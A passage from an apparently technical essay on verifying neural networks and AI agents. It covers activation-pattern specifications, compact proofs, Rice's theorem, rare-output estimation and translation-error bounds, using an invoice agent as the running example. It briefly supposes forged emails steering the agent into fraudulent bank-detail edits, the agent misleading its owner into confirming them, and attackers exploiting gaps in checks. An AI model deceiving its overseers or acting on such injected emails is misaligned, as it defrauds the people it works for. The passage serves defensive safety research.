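Most of the competition's image benchmarks cover only inputs close to one example. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) showed that any two images of the same digit in a standard collection of handwritten digits differ by far more than the changes that verifiers could handle. Even proofs covering the close surroundings of every training image would cover none of the test images.

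They proposed describing the region by which units in the network are active. A neural activation pattern specifies a set A of units that must be active and a set D of units that must be inactive. The remaining units may be in either state. An input belongs to the region if running the network on it produces the pattern. In the network with two hidden units, the pattern "h₂ is active" covers every input with x₁ > x₂, which is half of all possible inputs.

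To find a pattern for the digit 1, Geng and colleagues ran the network on all training images of a 1 and counted how often each unit was active. Units active for at least 99% of the images went into A, and units active for at most 1% went into D. They then used a verifier called Marabou to prove that the network classifies every possible input with this pattern as a 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%.

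The proof covers much more than those 959 images, including images that look nothing like a digit. Around one image of a 1, the verifier found altered images that the network labelled as three different wrong digits, but none of them has the pattern. When Geng and colleagues required all of the training images, instead of 99%, to agree on a unit, the pattern had fewer conditions and covered 99% of the test images, but it also included inputs that the network misclassifies.

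In the follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed as many units from a pattern as they could without losing the proof. One of their examples is a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Proofs about the surroundings of three example situations covered 4% of the situations in which the network advises a weak left turn. A pattern common to the three examples covered 11%, a pattern learned from the whole region covered 26%, and a version of that pattern with fewer units covered 32%. The networks in this aircraft system have only 300 units each. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, verification was impractical, so Geng and colleagues could only estimate which units matter.

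These proofs have the form a permission rule needs because they derive a guarantee about a model's output from a condition on its internals. The owner could also use such a pattern while the agent is running. If a new email produces the verified pattern, the guarantee applies; otherwise, the rule returns *undecided*. However, a pattern refers to particular units of one network, so it would have to be found again for every model. A version for the shared format would instead use conditions on z, such as "the confirmation entry is above 0.8", and the verifier would have to analyse the adapter as well as the agent.

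### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

Marabou does not require an explanation of why a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such an explanation can make a proof shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. A computer can try all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs.

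In these models, the attention head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number just below it, and copies whatever it attends to into the output. As a result, the model usually outputs the largest number. A proof based on the model's structure shows that if the model answers correctly for certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it also answers correctly for the inputs that mix them, which leaves far fewer cases to check.

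Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simpler approximations. To keep the proof valid, Gross and colleagues assume that everything the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as it could. The table gives the average guaranteed accuracy for several kinds of proof.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
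| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| A crude approximation of the path that bypasses attention | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

Some understanding of the mechanism makes the proof about four million times shorter and weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further weakens the guarantee quickly. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger for models that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism, because a good explanation should give a strong guarantee from a short proof. It cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

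The main obstacle is that errors add up. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and Gross and colleagues could approximate each matrix with a small error. But a proof has to allow for the worst way those errors could combine, and this worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee became worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why small errors don't build up. If this is a problem in one layer, it will be much worse in the dozens of layers of a language model.

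A guarantee about average accuracy is also weak for the invoice agent. An accuracy of at least 95.3% allows mistakes on up to about one input in 21, and the proof doesn't identify which inputs the agent would get wrong.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. This can seem to make verdicts that cover every input hopeless.

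No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it ever makes an unconfirmed edit. If one could, then for any program P that makes no edits, we could write a new program that runs P and makes an unconfirmed edit if P finishes. The new program would make an unconfirmed edit only if P finishes, so we could use the procedure to determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

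Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite the result that checking the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete. So a procedure exists that always gets the right answer, although every known one can take exponentially long. In their 2022 paper, Geng and colleagues go too far when they conclude that verifying any non-trivial property of a neural network is undecidable because a network is also a program. The theorem behind that conclusion needs programs that might run forever, and an ordinary network always finishes after a fixed number of steps.

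A language model with a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle a computer could try them all. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that this is impractical because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 20 tokens. The paper concludes that verification needs inputs with a compact formal description. The owner could move towards this by accepting changes of bank details only through a form with a few fixed fields.

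Rice's theorem becomes relevant if an agent can write and run its own programs with no limit on time or memory. Even then, programmers can prove properties of a particular program, as they often do for ordinary software. A general procedure for checking programs can also exist if it sometimes returns *undecided*. The owner can avoid the theorem by limiting how many steps the agent may take for each invoice.

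### Programmes for guaranteed safety

Some researchers want proofs or similarly strong guarantees to become a condition for using powerful AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as critical infrastructure, and should then meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to demonstrate that a system is safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence. They also argue that research could plausibly produce such guarantees without making the systems uncompetitive.

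The argument about who should carry the burden of proof is persuasive even if full proofs remain out of reach, because developers could meet that burden with other strong evidence. The claim about feasibility is much harder to accept given the results so far. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves a model that writes text, and even some small image classifiers are too hard to verify. On six networks trained to be robust, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

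Outcomes are even harder to guarantee. Proving that no money will reach a fraudster would require a precise mathematical description of the bank, the suppliers and everyone who might send an email. If that description is wrong, money could still reach a fraudster even if the proof has no errors.

It is much easier to guarantee that a particular act won't happen. The owner could put an ordinary program between the agent and the accounts system to block new bank details unless the log contains a matching confirmation. A programmer could prove this short program correct without knowing anything about the agent's internals. This is probably the best guarantee available for acts that a program can block. But the program wouldn't stop the agent from misleading the owner into confirming a fraudulent edit, and it would stop the trick with a second supplier record only if someone had thought to include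 new records in the check.

### Estimating rare outputs instead

Without a proof, an estimate of how often the agent fails would still be useful. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues extended a trend in test results, whereas Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to use the model itself to estimate the chance of a rare output. They gave small transformers eight kinds of input, such as English text, Spanish text and computer code, and estimated how often each model would choose a particular token that was so unlikely that ordinary sampling would usually find no cases.

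Some methods search for inputs that produce a particular token, then correct for having searched. This is called importance sampling. If the search makes the token 1,000 times as likely as normal, each case it finds counts for a thousandth as much as a case found by random sampling.

Other methods extrapolate from the activations. One, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), divides each activation into two parts and assumes that the parts vary independently. It can then pair the first part of any activation with the second part of any other, so 10,000 inputs yield 100 million artificial activations. If a few of these produce the token, QLD can estimate a probability far too small to measure by ordinary sampling.

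The table shows average error scores for two of the models, where lower is better.

| Method | One model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| The same estimate every time | 6.47 | 6.87 |
| Extrapolation from a bell curve | 5.77 | 6.12 |
| Extrapolation by QLD | 3.82 | 4.94 |
| Importance sampling guided by gradients | 2.22 | 3.23 |
| Importance sampling by a random walk | 3.29 | 3.16 |

The searches did best on average, but they depend on finding an input that produces the output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no such input for the rarest outputs, so its estimate falls to zero. This is the worst error for the owner, who would take the zero as good news. Methods that recombine activations can fail because the parts may be uncorrelated without being independent, and the resulting errors mostly make rare events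 look too common.

The same paper describes a way to break a rare event into steps that are less rare. Suppose a score rises as the agent gets closer to an unconfirmed edit. If one email in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on for six levels, the chance of reaching the last is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The evaluator can estimate each step from a modest sample, but needs such a score and a way to produce more emails that reach a given level.

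Estimates could also help with the errors that ruined the shorter proofs. Gross and colleagues, whose work the Alignment Research Center funded, suggest replacing the worst case with a typical one. In a calculation, 100 errors of up to 0.01 each could add up to 1, but if they are independent, they would typically add up to about 0.1. An estimate based on the typical case is much tighter, but it is not a guarantee, and an attacker may look for inputs on which the errors do add up.

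### When a proof about the translation applies to the model

A shared format adds one more condition. Suppose a verifier proves that no state in the format can lead to a forbidden edit. The agent doesn't run on the translated state, so the proof applies to the agent only if the translation is close enough.

Let h be the agent's real activations at one layer, and ĥ the version that an adapter has carried into the shared format and back. The agent's later layers turn activations into a score s, and the agent makes the edit if s is above a threshold τ. Suppose that:

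- the verifier has proved that s(ĥ) is at most τ − m, so there is a safety margin m;
- the translation error ‖h − ĥ‖ is never more than ε;
- changing the activations by a distance d never changes s by more than K × d.

Then

s(h) ≤ s(ĥ) + K‖h − ĥ‖ ≤ τ − m + Kε

and the agent will not make the edit as long as Kε ≤ m. With a margin of 0.5 and K = 5, the translation error must never exceed 0.1.

Explained variance doesn't provide such an ε, because it is an average. At an explained variance of 0.8, the typical error is about 45% of the typical distance between an activation and the average activation, since √0.2 ≈ 0.45. The average also implies that at most 1% of positions have an error more than ten times the typical one. This limits how common large errors are on text like the test text, but not how large they can be. Similarly, if an extracted program matches its network on only 90% of inputs,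 that figure limits how often the two differ on such inputs, but not by how much.

K is just as much of a problem. If each of 15 remaining layers could double a difference, K could be as high as 2¹⁵, or 32,768, and the translation error would have to stay below 0.000015. Differences probably grow much less in practice, but a proof needs a limit that always holds. Developers could train models with a low limit, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this would prevent the sharply focused attention that models need to carry out algorithms.

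The owner can at least measure the translation error for each email while the agent is running. The rule could return *undecided* whenever the error exceeds ε, and the proof would then cover every email that passes this check, including ones nobody has thought of. The proof would still need a value for K.

A more drastic solution is to make the agent run on the translation. If the later layers receive ĥ instead of h, there is no translation error left to bound. In SharedSAE, replacing activations this way made predictions on ordinary text only slightly worse, but the agent might lose a rare feature that it needs for its work. A proof could establish that this agent never edits bank details while the confirmation entry is off, but a forged email could still turn that entry on.
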